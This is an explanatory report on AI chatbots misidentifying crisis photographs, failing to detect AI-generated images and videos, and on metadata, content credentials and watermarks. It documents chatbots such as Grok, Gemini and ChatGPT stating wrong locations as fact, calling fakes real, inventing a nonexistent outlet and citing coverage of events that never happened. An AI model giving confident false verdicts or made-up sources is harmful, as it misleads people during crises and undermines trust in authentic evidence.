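These are small or older models, and the chatbots people use in 2026 probably do better. But in all three studies, most of the photographs show events from 2023 or earlier, which may have been in the models' training data. Pictures of events too new to be in any model's training data are a harder test, and these are the pictures people ask chatbots about during a crisis.

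### The pull towards familiar events

In March 2026 a photograph circulated of a cemetery in Minab, in southern Iran, where people were preparing graves for the victims of a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. It shows more than 60 freshly dug graves in rows of 20, with dozens more marked out in front of them. Gemini placed the scene in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, and Grok placed it in Jakarta. Each time the Guardian objected to Gemini's answer, Gemini gave another wrong one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* lists both chatbots' answers as false claims about an authentic photograph. Researchers confirmed where it was taken using satellite images and other visual evidence.

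Both of the wrong cities had buried large numbers of people within a few years, and news photographers had recorded it: Kahramanmaraş after the earthquakes of February 2023, Jakarta during the Covid-19 pandemic. The cemetery in Minab had been in the news for days. An elementary rule of probability, Bayes' rule, shows how such a difference could produce the wrong answer even if the assistant reads the picture well:

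P(site | photo) ∝ P(site) × P(photo | site)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how probable the site seemed before anyone looked at the picture. The second is the likelihood, which is how well the picture fits the site. Their product, scaled so that all the candidates add up to 100%, is the posterior, the probability of each site given the picture. Suppose an assistant considers three burial sites. Two are familiar from years of news coverage, and the third, which is new, is the correct one.

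| Site | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar site A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.300 | about 60% |
| Familiar site B | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.195 | about 39% |
| True but unfamiliar site | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | about 2% |

Although the true site fits the photograph best, it ranks last in probability. It fits 1.8 times as well as site A, but site A started out 60 times as probable. An assistant that reports only the most probable answer will name site A, and the user won't learn that the true site was a candidate.

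With the same numbers, an objection from the user may not help. If the user rules out site A, only site B and Minab remain, and site B's probability rises to about 96%. The assistant switches to site B and is wrong again. With ten familiar cemeteries on the list instead of two, it could give ten wrong answers before reaching Minab.

A clue that rarely occurs at the familiar sites would help. If a certain kind of Persian sign appeared in half of all photographs from the true site and in one in 200 from the others, seeing one would raise the true site's probability to about 65%. Rows of bare earth contain no such clue. A caption can also help. If someone posted the picture as a scene from Minab, days after a reported strike there, a sensible checker would treat Minab as a serious possibility from the start. Raising its prior probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would bring it to about 64%, even without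 the sign. Captions in wartime are often false, so this wouldn't prove the location, but it would be reason enough to check satellite pictures of Minab before those of Turkey.

All of these numbers are invented to illustrate how the mistakes could come about. They were not measured on Gemini, Grok or any other system, and there is no evidence that an assistant does this calculation. The prior could come from training, since a model that has seen thousands of pictures of one disaster may recognise that disaster more readily. It could also come from a search, because a query such as "rows of freshly dug graves" brings up more pages about events that more people have written about.

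The Tow Center's photograph of Pope Leo XIV, which Gregorio Borgia took for AP at the Vatican in May 2025, fits the account well. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican, but most also misidentified the man, usually as Pope Francis and sometimes as Benedict XVI, and so got the date and the photographer wrong. CJR suggests that this may be because far more pictures of the earlier popes had been published. Leo had become pope only that month, so a model whose training ended earlier would have been trained on thousands of pictures of a man in white robes at the Vatican, none of them showing Leo.

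Models made a similar error with one of Bellingcat's test photographs that had no connection to the news. It shows the seafront at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right, but many then named Scheveningen, a better-known Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. They apparently chose a familiar place over one that fitted the picture better, though AI Mode did find Noordwijk. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro put the beach in France, a mistake that the fame of a place does not obviously explain.

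### The photographs from Gaza

The best-documented cases come from the summer of 2025, when people on X asked Grok about press photographs of hunger in Gaza. Grok placed them in other countries and other years:

| What the photograph shows | Photographer and date | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, in her mother's arms | Omar al-Qattaa, AFP, 2 August 2025 | Amal Hussain, aged seven, in Yemen in October 2018 |
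| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two, with his mother | Jehad Alshrafi, AP, 23 July 2025 | A hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016 |
| A starving child | Omar al-Qattaa, AFP, July 2025 | Yemen in 2016 |
| A girl begging for food at a community kitchen | Abdel Kareem Hana, AP, 26 July 2025 | A Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014 |

Grok gave the same wrong country and year, "Yemen, 2016", for three pictures in two separate incidents. Orsini and Mahieddine describe an AFP picture by al-Qattaa that the French newspaper *Libération* had published. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traces two other pictures, which the American senator Bernie Sanders had posted, to Alshrafi of AP. AFP did not name the child in al-Qattaa's earlier photograph, so it is unclear whether al-Qattaa also photographed Yazan.

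In each case the wrong answer was a crisis that had been in the news for years. Grok gave Mariam Dawwas the name of Amal Hussain, a starving child whose photograph in the *New York Times* had drawn worldwide attention to the famine in Yemen in 2018. Its answer about Yazan also suggests that the details came from somewhere other than the picture. Grok described children in a hospital, but according to DW, AP's caption says that Yazan and his mother were at home in the Shati refugee camp.

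Grok gave different dates and places for the picture of the girl at the community kitchen. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) describes two versions besides the reply that put her near Sinjar mountain on 10 August. In one, Rodi Said of Reuters had photographed her on 11 August, on the way to the Syrian border. In the other, from an exchange with Grok posted by a Facebook user, she was at a border crossing at Fishkhabour on 13 August. If Grok had matched the picture to a particular photograph from 2014, the date and place should have stayed the same. It seems more likely that Grok settled on the flight of the Yazidis, a religious minority whom Islamic State attacked that August, and filled in the details afresh for each user.

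Real photographs existed that the chatbot could have confused with Hana's. Dirga looked through the pictures Reuters published in 2014. One by Said shows a girl of about the same age with similar features, and another, by Youssef Boudlal, has a caption about a Yazidi girl fleeing the violence in Sinjar. Neither matches the picture from Gaza, but in the model's terms, the likelihoods were close enough that the prior determined the answer.

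In the early hours of 28 July, after other users had objected, Grok correctly credited Hana and cited AP's archive, but about thirty hours later it again identified the girl as Yazidi. The familiarity account can explain this reversal if each reply starts afresh. A search that happens to reach AP's page supplies the kind of clue that overrides any prior, while a reply without that page falls back on the most familiar event. The account does not fit perfectly, because by then the correct answer was easy to find and Grok had already found it once.

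### Politics, prompts and the habits of fact-checkers

Some observers offered a simpler, political explanation for Grok's answers. Louis de Diesbach, the researcher AFP interviewed, said Grok has pronounced biases in line with Elon Musk's ideology. Its errors about Gaza helped people who wanted to deny that there was hunger there.

The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because any wrong location for a correctly captioned photograph of suffering in Gaza casts doubt on that suffering. A chatbot that picked countries at random would have the same effect. Chatbots from companies Musk does not control made the same kind of error, which is more telling. Mistral's Le Chat also placed Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, and Google's Gemini placed the Minab graves in Turkey. Grok's answer had already spread widely online when AFP published its report, though, so Le Chat may have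 repeated Grok's mistake if it searched the web.

Diesbach's own description of how a chatbot might handle such a picture is closer to the probability account. He said it might typically answer that the photo could have come from Yemen, Gaza, or almost any country with a famine. That would have been a fair summary of the visual evidence, but Grok stated one of the possibilities as fact.

Adam Berry, a data scientist at the University of Technology Sydney, suspected that Grok's published instructions had played a part. They directed it to look for sources from all sides when a controversial question needed a search, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. If Berry is right, Grok may have discounted the news reports that would have identified the photographs. That would not explain why it named Yemen or Sinjar, so the instruction about media bias and a tendency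 to choose familiar events could both have contributed. Asking the same questions with and without that instruction would separate the two effects, but Berry was not reporting the result of such a test.

Some users' questions probably made errors more likely. One person asked Grok whether the picture of the girl was "from 2014" and whether the account that posted it was propagandist. Grok said the picture was from 2014. Chatbots are known to go along with what users suggest, so a question that proposes a date makes them more likely to give that date. But the user who asked only what year Sanders's pictures were from also got a wrong answer.

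Another explanation is that a model trained on thousands of fact-checks has learned that when someone asks about a shocking picture from a current war, the answer is often that it is years old and from somewhere else. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, as Geng and colleagues note, and Tonglet and colleagues report in the COVE paper that authentic images with the wrong context made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation fact-checkers examined in 2023. Berry told Dirga that Grok has learned what a fact-check looks like but may only be repeating its phrases. For example, Grok's claim that the girl's picture was "not from Gaza in 2025, despite recent misattributions" is worded like a fact-check.

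This explanation overlaps with the one about familiar events, but they predict different errors. If an assistant has learned to treat pictures as recycled, its errors should lean towards the past. If it favours the event with the most coverage, they should lean that way only when the past event is better known. In Full Fact's trial, Grok made the opposite error about the Saudi fire, taking an obscure old event for part of a heavily covered current war. The answers about the Glasgow fire went both ways, with Grok choosing the current war and two other chatbots choosing 2024.

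These few cases suggest that wrong answers tend towards heavily covered events rather than simply older ones, although a bias towards treating pictures as old could also have contributed to the errors in Gaza. A proper test would use photographs of new events that closely resemble old ones, both famous and obscure, and ask the same question about each with search on and off. The published geolocation tests don't measure this, because holiday photographs rarely resemble famous ones.

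## Judging whether an image was recorded or generated

Recognising the place in an image doesn't show whether a camera recorded the image, because anyone can ask an image generator for a picture of Tel Aviv's airport in ruins.

Unless its developer has added a dedicated detector, an assistant has to judge authenticity from what it sees in the picture and what it finds on the web. It may notice a visible flaw, such as a thumb that bends the wrong way, consider whether the scene is plausible, or look for news reports of the event. None of these checks tests how the file was made. Forensic software tries to test this by looking for inconsistent compression, irregular motion between frames or odd pixel statistics. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the traces that traditional methods look for.

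General-purpose models reason well about images but are not trained specifically to detect forgeries, according to *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of tools for detecting fake images. ChatGPT usually gives a verdict on whether an image is AI-generated, although OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix told NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated."

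Visible flaws come closest to forensic evidence. A hand that merges into a bottle is a strong sign that an image was generated, because cameras almost never record this. But an image without visible flaws may still have come from a better generator.

### Real events with fake pictures

In July 2025, pictures spread on social media of young Egyptians throwing bottles of food into the sea, hoping the current would carry them to Gaza. The pictures were AI-generated, as the fact-checking site PolitiFact explained in an article that Poynter (2025) republished. Some Egyptians really were throwing bottles of food into the sea, however. On 24 July, the day people were sharing the pictures, AJ+, an Al Jazeera channel, published a video of a man doing this. When a user on X asked Grok about the pictures, it replied that they were not AI-generated and showed "a real event from July 24, 2025". It gave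 other users the same answer.

Grok was right about the event, but the user had asked about the pictures, which contained better evidence. Many of the hands looked distorted, and one pair merged into a bottle. A bottle supposedly full of food floated too high in the water. Two of the images had Grok's watermark.

Like the Venice Beach shirt in the Valencia photograph, a news report of the event is evidence of whether a picture is real or generated only if it turns up more often for one kind of picture than the other. People who make fakes to get attention tend to choose events that are already in the news, so reports are nearly as common for generated pictures as for real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the press has reported the events shown in 90% of real crisis pictures and 80% of generated ones. Finding a report then raises the chance that a picture is real from 50% to 53%.

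A lack of reports can be more informative if the event is too big for the press to miss. If someone flattened Israel's main airport, news agencies around the world would report it within hours. In June 2025, the absence of such reports would have been a good reason to reject the caption on the AI-generated video of a bombed airport, but not to conclude that the video was generated, since it could have been real footage of somewhere else. The video took the form of a newscast narrated in Azeri and drew almost 7 million views, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

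Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times. DFRLab found that 31% of the early replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some replies attributed the damage to a missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at the airport on 4 May. That attack was real, but it took place weeks before the war between Israel and Iran began. Like the Egyptian bottles, it made the fake seem plausible.

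Grok became more accurate when a community note, a correction that X's users write and rate, appeared under the post. It cited the note 67 times when rejecting the video, although it still called the footage real in some replies. The video had not changed, so the improvement must have come from what people had written about it. The available text had the opposite effect with another fake video from the same week, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly said that video appeared to be real and cited CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN, whose reports about the war were accurate but didn't confirm that the video was real.

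Fact-checkers investigating such clips relied heavily on where they had first appeared. AAP FactCheck's *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict* traced one clip of a damaged terminal to an Instagram account that had posted it on 27 May 2025, before the war. The date rules out an Iranian strike in June, but it doesn't show that the clip is synthetic. The account's frequent posting of AI-generated content is better evidence of that. In August 2026, an X account passed off another old AI video as footage of a new Iranian strike on the airport. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) also used an earlier posting date, along with visual inconsistencies.

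Grok also gave conflicting answers to users who asked whether a video that appeared after the airport one was real. In March 2026, ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) described this AI-generated video, which showed people gathered around a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, the son of Iran's supreme leader, supposedly to pledge allegiance to him.

### Chatbots and their own companies' fakes

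*AI's blind spot*, an AFP report by Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), describes two cases from Asia in which a company's chatbot failed to recognise pictures from the company's own generator.

The first was a picture of Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker whom prosecutors had charged in a corruption scandal over flood control. His whereabouts were unknown, and the picture appeared to show him in Portugal. People trying to find him asked Google's AI Mode whether it was real, and AI Mode said it was. AFP tracked down the web developer who had made the picture "for fun" with Nano Banana, the image generator in Google's Gemini. He added "AI generated" to his post when he saw how many people were sharing it.

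The second picture, like the Egypt one, was a fake image of a real event. It purported to show men marching with flags and torches during deadly protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir in October 2025. AFP's analysis found that someone had created it with Gemini, yet both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine image of the protest.

These failures are understandable because producing a picture and interpreting one are different tasks, and a chatbot doesn't normally have a record of what its company's generator has made for other people. Without a watermark to read, it has to treat the picture like any other. Rossine Fallorina of the Sigla Research Center, a Philippine nonprofit, told AFP that the models can make things that resemble reality but can't tell whether those things are distinguishable from the real thing.

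In a more systematic test, NewsGuard analysts used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 20 videos, each promoting a false claim from NewsGuard's database (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Sora puts a small moving logo on its videos. The analysts removed it with a free online tool, then uploaded both versions of every video to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each version, so each chatbot gave 40 answers about the videos with the logo and 40 about those without.

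| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo | Tests in which it admitted it can't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 | 10% |

NewsGuard doesn't name the model versions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

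The two versions showed the same events, so the difference between the columns roughly measures how much the chatbots relied on the logo. Gemini gave 40 correct answers with the logo and nine without it. In most tests the chatbots cited the logo as evidence. They also mentioned distortions and unnatural lighting, but without the logo those clues rarely led them to the right answer. The removal tool may also have disturbed some subtler traces, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

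Even a visible logo helps only if the chatbot interprets it correctly. One clip about Pakistan sending Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran carried the Sora logo, but Grok identified the video as a report from "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist.

In other cases the chatbots cited news coverage of events that never happened. When asked about an unmarked video of an American immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini both said the incident was consistent with news sources or confirmed by them. These answers are worse than the ones about Egypt, which at least referred to reports that existed.

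NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures because they left the user uninformed. That is reasonable from the user's point of view, but "I can't tell" is a better answer than a wrong verdict, and by OpenAI's own account it would have been the accurate answer for ChatGPT. NewsGuard doesn't say how many failures were refusals, but the chatbots admitted their limits too rarely for such admissions to account for most of them. Anthropic's Claude did tell NPR that it couldn't authenticate pictures of the Israel-Iran war.

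The test also included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score. The results measure how often chatbots missed fakes, but not how often they would mistake real videos for fakes.

### Real photographs that chatbots reject

Chatbots sometimes mistake real photographs for fakes, which can be politically awkward. In June 2025, the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on the floor in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them. Some people gave the picture to ChatGPT, which wrongly told them it was fake. Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that his team had authenticated it.

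In the Tow Center's test, every chatbot rejected at least one real photograph. According to CJR, a chatbot given a downloaded copy and a screenshot of the same photograph sometimes labelled one real and the other AI-generated.

A screenshot shows the same scene as the download, and the scene's plausibility and the press coverage of the event are the same, but the files differ in things like size and compression. If those differences changed the verdict, the chatbot was reacting to file properties unrelated to whether a camera recorded the scene. The verdict may also have changed by chance, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Asking about the same file several times would show how much of the variation was chance, but CJR doesn't report doing this.

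The chatbots' explanations often included the false claim that the news media had never published the photograph. GPT-5's argument about the Reuters photograph from Gaza, for example, was that a thorough search had found no copy and that the press would probably have used such a striking picture if it were real.

### When a missing copy counts as evidence

GPT-5's argument is not a foolish one. Professional fact-checkers use it too: PolitiFact noted that a reverse image search had found no credible source using the Egyptian pictures. How much the argument is worth depends on how likely the search was to find a real photograph:

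P(real | no copy) = P(real) × (1 − r) / [P(real) × (1 − r) + P(generated)]

Here r is the share of real photographs that the search would find in a credible source. For simplicity, the formula assumes that no credible source has published the generated picture, so a search for it always finds nothing.

Suppose an image is equally likely to be real or generated before the search, and that if it is real, it has appeared in the press. If the search finds 95% of published photographs, an image with no match has about a 5% chance of being real (0.05 / 1.05). If the search finds only 10%, the chance is about 47% (0.90 / 1.90), barely below the original 50%.

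| Share of real photographs the search finds | Chance of real after an empty search, starting from 50% | Chance of real after an empty search, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% | 89% |

The last column describes a picture that the user already had good reason to think was real, for example because a reporter they trust had posted it. Even a very good search shouldn't convince that user that the picture is fake.

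The press had published all ten of the Tow Center's photographs, so a checker who got no results from a reverse image search would have been right to be suspicious. But the chatbots mostly searched by description, which is a weaker test and closer to the bottom row of the table. GPT-5 treated a failed description search as if it were as informative as a failed reverse image search.

The press may not have published a picture that an eyewitness has just posted. The share of real pictures that a search finds, r, is therefore the share the press has already published multiplied by the share of those that the search can find. If the press has published a fifth of real pictures and the search finds 95% of that fifth, r is only 0.19. An empty result then leaves a 45% chance that the picture is real, even though the search engine works very well.

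The same error appears in a system built specifically to check news videos. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as two checkers. One examined the frames and accompanying text for contradictions and signs of manipulation. The other wrote search queries, read the results and decided whether to search again. A small trained model, the judge, then combined their conclusions. In this study, a "fake" video is one that contains false or misleading information, whether or not any of its footage is AI-generated.

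A video from a Chinese platform reported that a man had fallen at a construction site and a steel rod had gone through his armpit and out of the back of his head. The accident was real. The first checker called it highly improbable and judged the video fake, although its instructions said that implausibility alone was not enough. The second found no credible news report of the accident and also judged the video fake. Luo and his co-authors point out that the accident may have happened where there is little reporting in English, or that local outlets may have used different words for it. They describe the mistake as treating a lack of evidence for the accident as evidence that it didn't happen.

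Both checkers also wrongly called a TikTok video of Joe Biden dated 29 February 2024 fake. The first claimed that February 2024 had only 28 days, although 2024 was a leap year. The second found nothing to confirm the events on that date. Because the checkers agreed, the judge had little basis for overruling them.

These are single examples, but the paper also tabulates every combination of verdicts, from which one can work out how often each checker called a video fake:

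| Videos | Checker without search | Checker with search |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from two Chinese platforms | 14 of 238 (6%) | 95 of 238 (40%) |
| Fake, from two Chinese platforms | 153 of 304 (50%) | 217 of 304 (71%) |
| Real, from TikTok | 72 of 200 (36%) | 101 of 200 (51%) |
| Fake, from TikTok | 54 of 99 (55%) | 85 of 99 (86%) |

The checker with web access caught more of the fakes but also rejected many more real videos, including half of those from TikTok. The table doesn't show how many rejections resulted from searches that found nothing, and the two checkers had different instructions, so search may not account for the whole difference. Still, the results are consistent with the checker often taking a lack of coverage as proof of fabrication.

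The judge model overruled the search-based checker on most of the real videos the checker had rejected (83 of the 101 from TikTok). It could do this because the researchers had trained it on labelled examples from the same collections. A person who asks a chatbot about a new picture has no such model to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

### What newer models can see

Models have improved since the Tow Center's test, though the amount depends on the type of content. In *VideoVeritas* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 63.4% of generated videos on average and Gemini 3 Pro Preview detected 86.3%. *TextFake* (2026) tested three models on text-heavy images, such as imitation social media posts. On the Turkish images, GPT-5.4 was correct about 67% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 77%, and Gemini 3 Pro 92%.

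*TextFake* prompted the models to inspect low-level traces, including how individual written characters were drawn, instead of asking them whether the image looked real. This is a sensible way to steer a model away from judging plausibility, but it works best on images with plenty of lettering, and a photograph of a flood may have none.

Newer generators have improved too. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six models on AI-generated pictures of faces and found that detection rates depended heavily on the generator. The models had the most trouble with pictures from Gemini 3, detecting 50.4% of them on average.

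The test most relevant to crises comes from Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other events that matter to the public. They then gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a written description, and obtained 16,056 fakes. This imitates a likely form of abuse, in which someone animates a real photograph of a disaster. The researchers removed the sound and encoded all the clips in the same format so that a model couldn't tell them apart by file type.

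They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = (share of real clips called real + share of generated clips called generated) / 2

A model that calls every clip real scores 50%, because it is right about all the real clips and none of the generated ones. GPT-5.5 did little better. It recognised more than 99% of the real clips but caught only 2.9% to 4.4% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt. If a clip is equally likely to be real or generated, a verdict of "real" from GPT-5.5 raises the chance that it is real to only about 51%, though its rare verdicts of "generated" are stronger evidence.

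Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten general-purpose models, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. It caught a little over half of the fakes, which implies that it rejected roughly a quarter of the real clips. Someone who relied on it during a disaster would dismiss a lot of authentic footage. Its scores ranged from 74.5% on the easiest generator to 54.3% on the hardest, Seedance 2.0.

GPT-5.5 seems to detect differences between real and fake clips that its verdicts don't reflect. When the researchers asked it to rate how fake each clip looked, it rated the fake higher than the matching real clip about 62% of the time, counting ties as half, but when it had to decide, it called nearly every clip real. Some smaller models' verdicts changed drastically with the wording of the prompt. One version of Alibaba's Qwen caught 85.2% of the fakes when asked for a simple verdict, but 5.5% when it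 also had to score several aspects of the video.

Liang and colleagues asked for separate scores on five aspects of each video, but Gemini gave all five the same score in 55% of its answers. To a user, such scores can look like five findings from a forensic examination, though they might reflect a single overall impression.

Gemini may have done far worse here than its 86% in *VideoVeritas* partly because of the real first frame. In a side experiment, Liang and colleagues made fakes with one generator and tested them on models trained to detect generated video. On average, these models caught 70.5% of the fakes when the generator worked from text alone, 42.7% when it also had a real first frame, and 28.3% when it had a real last frame as well. The two studies also used different videos and slightly different versions of Gemini.

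General-purpose chatbots might mistake real footage for fake less often when it shows something ordinary. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), which uses the quiet close-up videos that people watch to relax, GPT-5 labeled two of 100 real videos fake and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 10 of 92 fake. Those rates can't be assumed to apply to war footage, which has more features that a model can mistake for signs of generation, such as smoke, damage and camera shake.

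People also found the crisis videos hard to judge. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from freely available generators but 52.9% of those from commercial ones. People most needed help with the 633 fakes that all five of their reviewers took for real, but Gemini offered very little, as its balanced accuracy on those fell below 55%.

Adding a dedicated detector wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Seven established detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier collections, but on this one they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator, where chance is 50%. One of the specially trained models, Skyra, apparently relied on the length of the clips. When the researchers made all the fakes from one generator about five seconds long, the share Skyra detected rose from 34% to 96%. That gain nearly disappeared when they replaced the timestamps in its input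 with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged.

Sharing makes detection even harder. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing videos on social media, the share of fakes that the specially trained models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The researchers didn't report this comparison for chatbots. But most of the videos that people ask chatbots about have already been shared on social media, which may have removed the faint traces a detector needs.

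Yu and colleagues tested whether online search can make up for what a model can't see in a video. The nine models they tested could look for related videos, compare them with the one in question and search again. The researchers chose 222 manipulated videos in which neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro could detect the manipulation from the video alone, and listed three to five false points in each.

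GPT-5.5 did best, with 61% of the points. It found 99% of them in videos that combined footage of a real event with other footage to exaggerate or play down the event's severity. It did much worse when the false material was AI-generated, finding 17% of the points for inserted segments, 14% for altered objects and 11% for swapped faces. Gemini did better on swapped faces, with 31%. The researchers chose videos that were hard to detect by eye, so these figures can't serve as general error rates.

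The type of manipulation still affects what a search can find. If someone has cut up real footage, a search can find the original and show what is missing or out of order. A generated segment has no original, although the real footage around it does. Yu and colleagues found that the models often detected that such a segment didn't belong, but labeled it a splice from another real video.

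## Metadata, content credentials and watermarks

An image file may contain more direct evidence of where the image came from than a distorted hand or an empty search result. A camera may have stored the time and place in the file, an editing program may have attached a signed history, or an image generator may have hidden a mark in the pixels. But a chatbot can use these signals only if its developer has connected it to software that reads them, and many pictures lose some or all of them before they reach the user.

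### Camera metadata

A camera stores EXIF data with a picture, including the time from the device's own clock and, if location recording is on, the coordinates. News agencies often add a caption and a credit in another format, IPTC metadata. Anyone who has the original file can read both kinds of metadata with ordinary photo software.

EXIF data comes closest to answering the questions people ask about crisis photographs, but it is weak proof. It is unsigned, so nothing in the file shows whether it has changed since the camera wrote it, and it is easy to edit, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*. The recorded time can also be wrong by accident if the camera's clock is wrong. The coordinates are best treated as a suggestion to check against the buildings and hills in the picture.

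Most platforms strip EXIF data, so people who ask a chatbot about a picture from social media rarely have any to check. A screenshot doesn't help, because it is a new file. Any date in its metadata is when the screenshot was taken, which could be years after the event.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are metadata with a signature. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the basic unit is a manifest, a signed set of statements about a file. In outline, it works like this:

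1. A camera, editing program or image generator writes the statements. They might record that a camera took the picture at a certain time, or that an AI model produced it.
2. The software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data, and puts it in the manifest. Unlike the fingerprints that image search engines use, this code changes completely if a single covered pixel changes.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that shows whose key it is.
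4. Anyone's software can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has altered the statements or the covered data, the check fails.
5. An editing program that supports the standard adds and signs its own entry, so the file carries a history of its changes.

The first consumer camera that could attach content credentials to its photos was Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to do this in its built-in camera app, according to *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026). OpenAI has attached credentials to pictures from its image models since 2024.

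A valid credential shows that the named signer made the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were true or complete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene was genuine. For example, a camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a staged rescue.

The signature may also cover less of the file than users expect. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA for allowing an "exclusion range", a part of the file that can change without causing the check to fail. The paper argues that a sound system would detect any change to the file, including changes to its other metadata. A valid credential therefore doesn't necessarily show that the EXIF data stored beside it is unaltered.

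Young and colleagues consider high-confidence results impossible when a conventional offline camera signs its own pictures, and they want manufacturers to put the signing in a protected part of the hardware. A camera's credential is still much better evidence than EXIF data alone, but its strength depends on the device as well as the name in the certificate.

The main practical problem is that credentials get lost. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, and so can simply saving a file. In January 2026, a reporter at The Decoder saved the same video from OpenAI's Sora in two ways. The file he got with the download button had its credentials, but the one he got by right-clicking and choosing "Save as" had none. People who received the second file could not have told from it that credentials had ever existed.

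### SynthID and other invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark avoids this problem by putting the information in the picture itself. The best documented is Google's SynthID, which *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called an encoder alters the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see. A second network, the decoder, can later check a picture for the pattern without needing the original or the prompt.

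Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark images from any generator, including other companies'. In May 2026, OpenAI began using SynthID alongside content credentials for images made with ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex. The mark can carry a small amount of data, far less than a manifest.

A stronger pattern survives more editing but is more likely to spoil the picture, and storing more data in it makes it harder both to preserve the picture and to survive edits. Gowal and colleagues tested the pattern against everyday changes such as compression. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini, says the mark will usually survive rescaling, recolouring and compression. It usually survives a screenshot too, since a screenshot copies the pixels. It may not survive many alterations in a row, and the European Broadcasting Union's comparison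 of detectors (EBU, 2026) reports a case in which Google's tool missed the mark in a photograph of a screen showing a generated image.

A watermark can also support content credentials by carrying an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. A checker can then recover the file's history after the manifest has been lost from the file. Young and colleagues consider this one of the most promising approaches, but it works only if the checker's software can fetch the stored copy. In August 2026, Gemini couldn't use credentials stored outside the file.

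A SynthID mark is evidence that a participating company's AI tool made or edited at least part of the picture. Gowal and colleagues stress that detecting the mark differs from detecting AI-generated content in general. The decoder checks for one known pattern, so it can't distinguish a photograph from an AI-generated picture that lacks the pattern. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's detector checks for marks from its parent company's tools. Nvidia has a general detector, which checks video for statistical traces instead of a watermark.

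### Which assistants can read them

The companies' own descriptions show large differences between products in the second half of 2026:

| Product | SynthID | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's own marks only, as of August | Yes, with restrictions |
| Google Search and Chrome | Yes, in Search since May and in Chrome later | Announced in May for later in the year |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Not part of the announced service |
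| ChatGPT | No stated ability | No stated ability |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's marks only | Only OpenAI's count as detected |

Neither Google nor OpenAI claims that its chatbot reads EXIF data. Google's help page suggests that users look for it themselves in the original file. OpenAI says the model doesn't process image metadata, so ChatGPT would need to open the file with a separate program to read the metadata.

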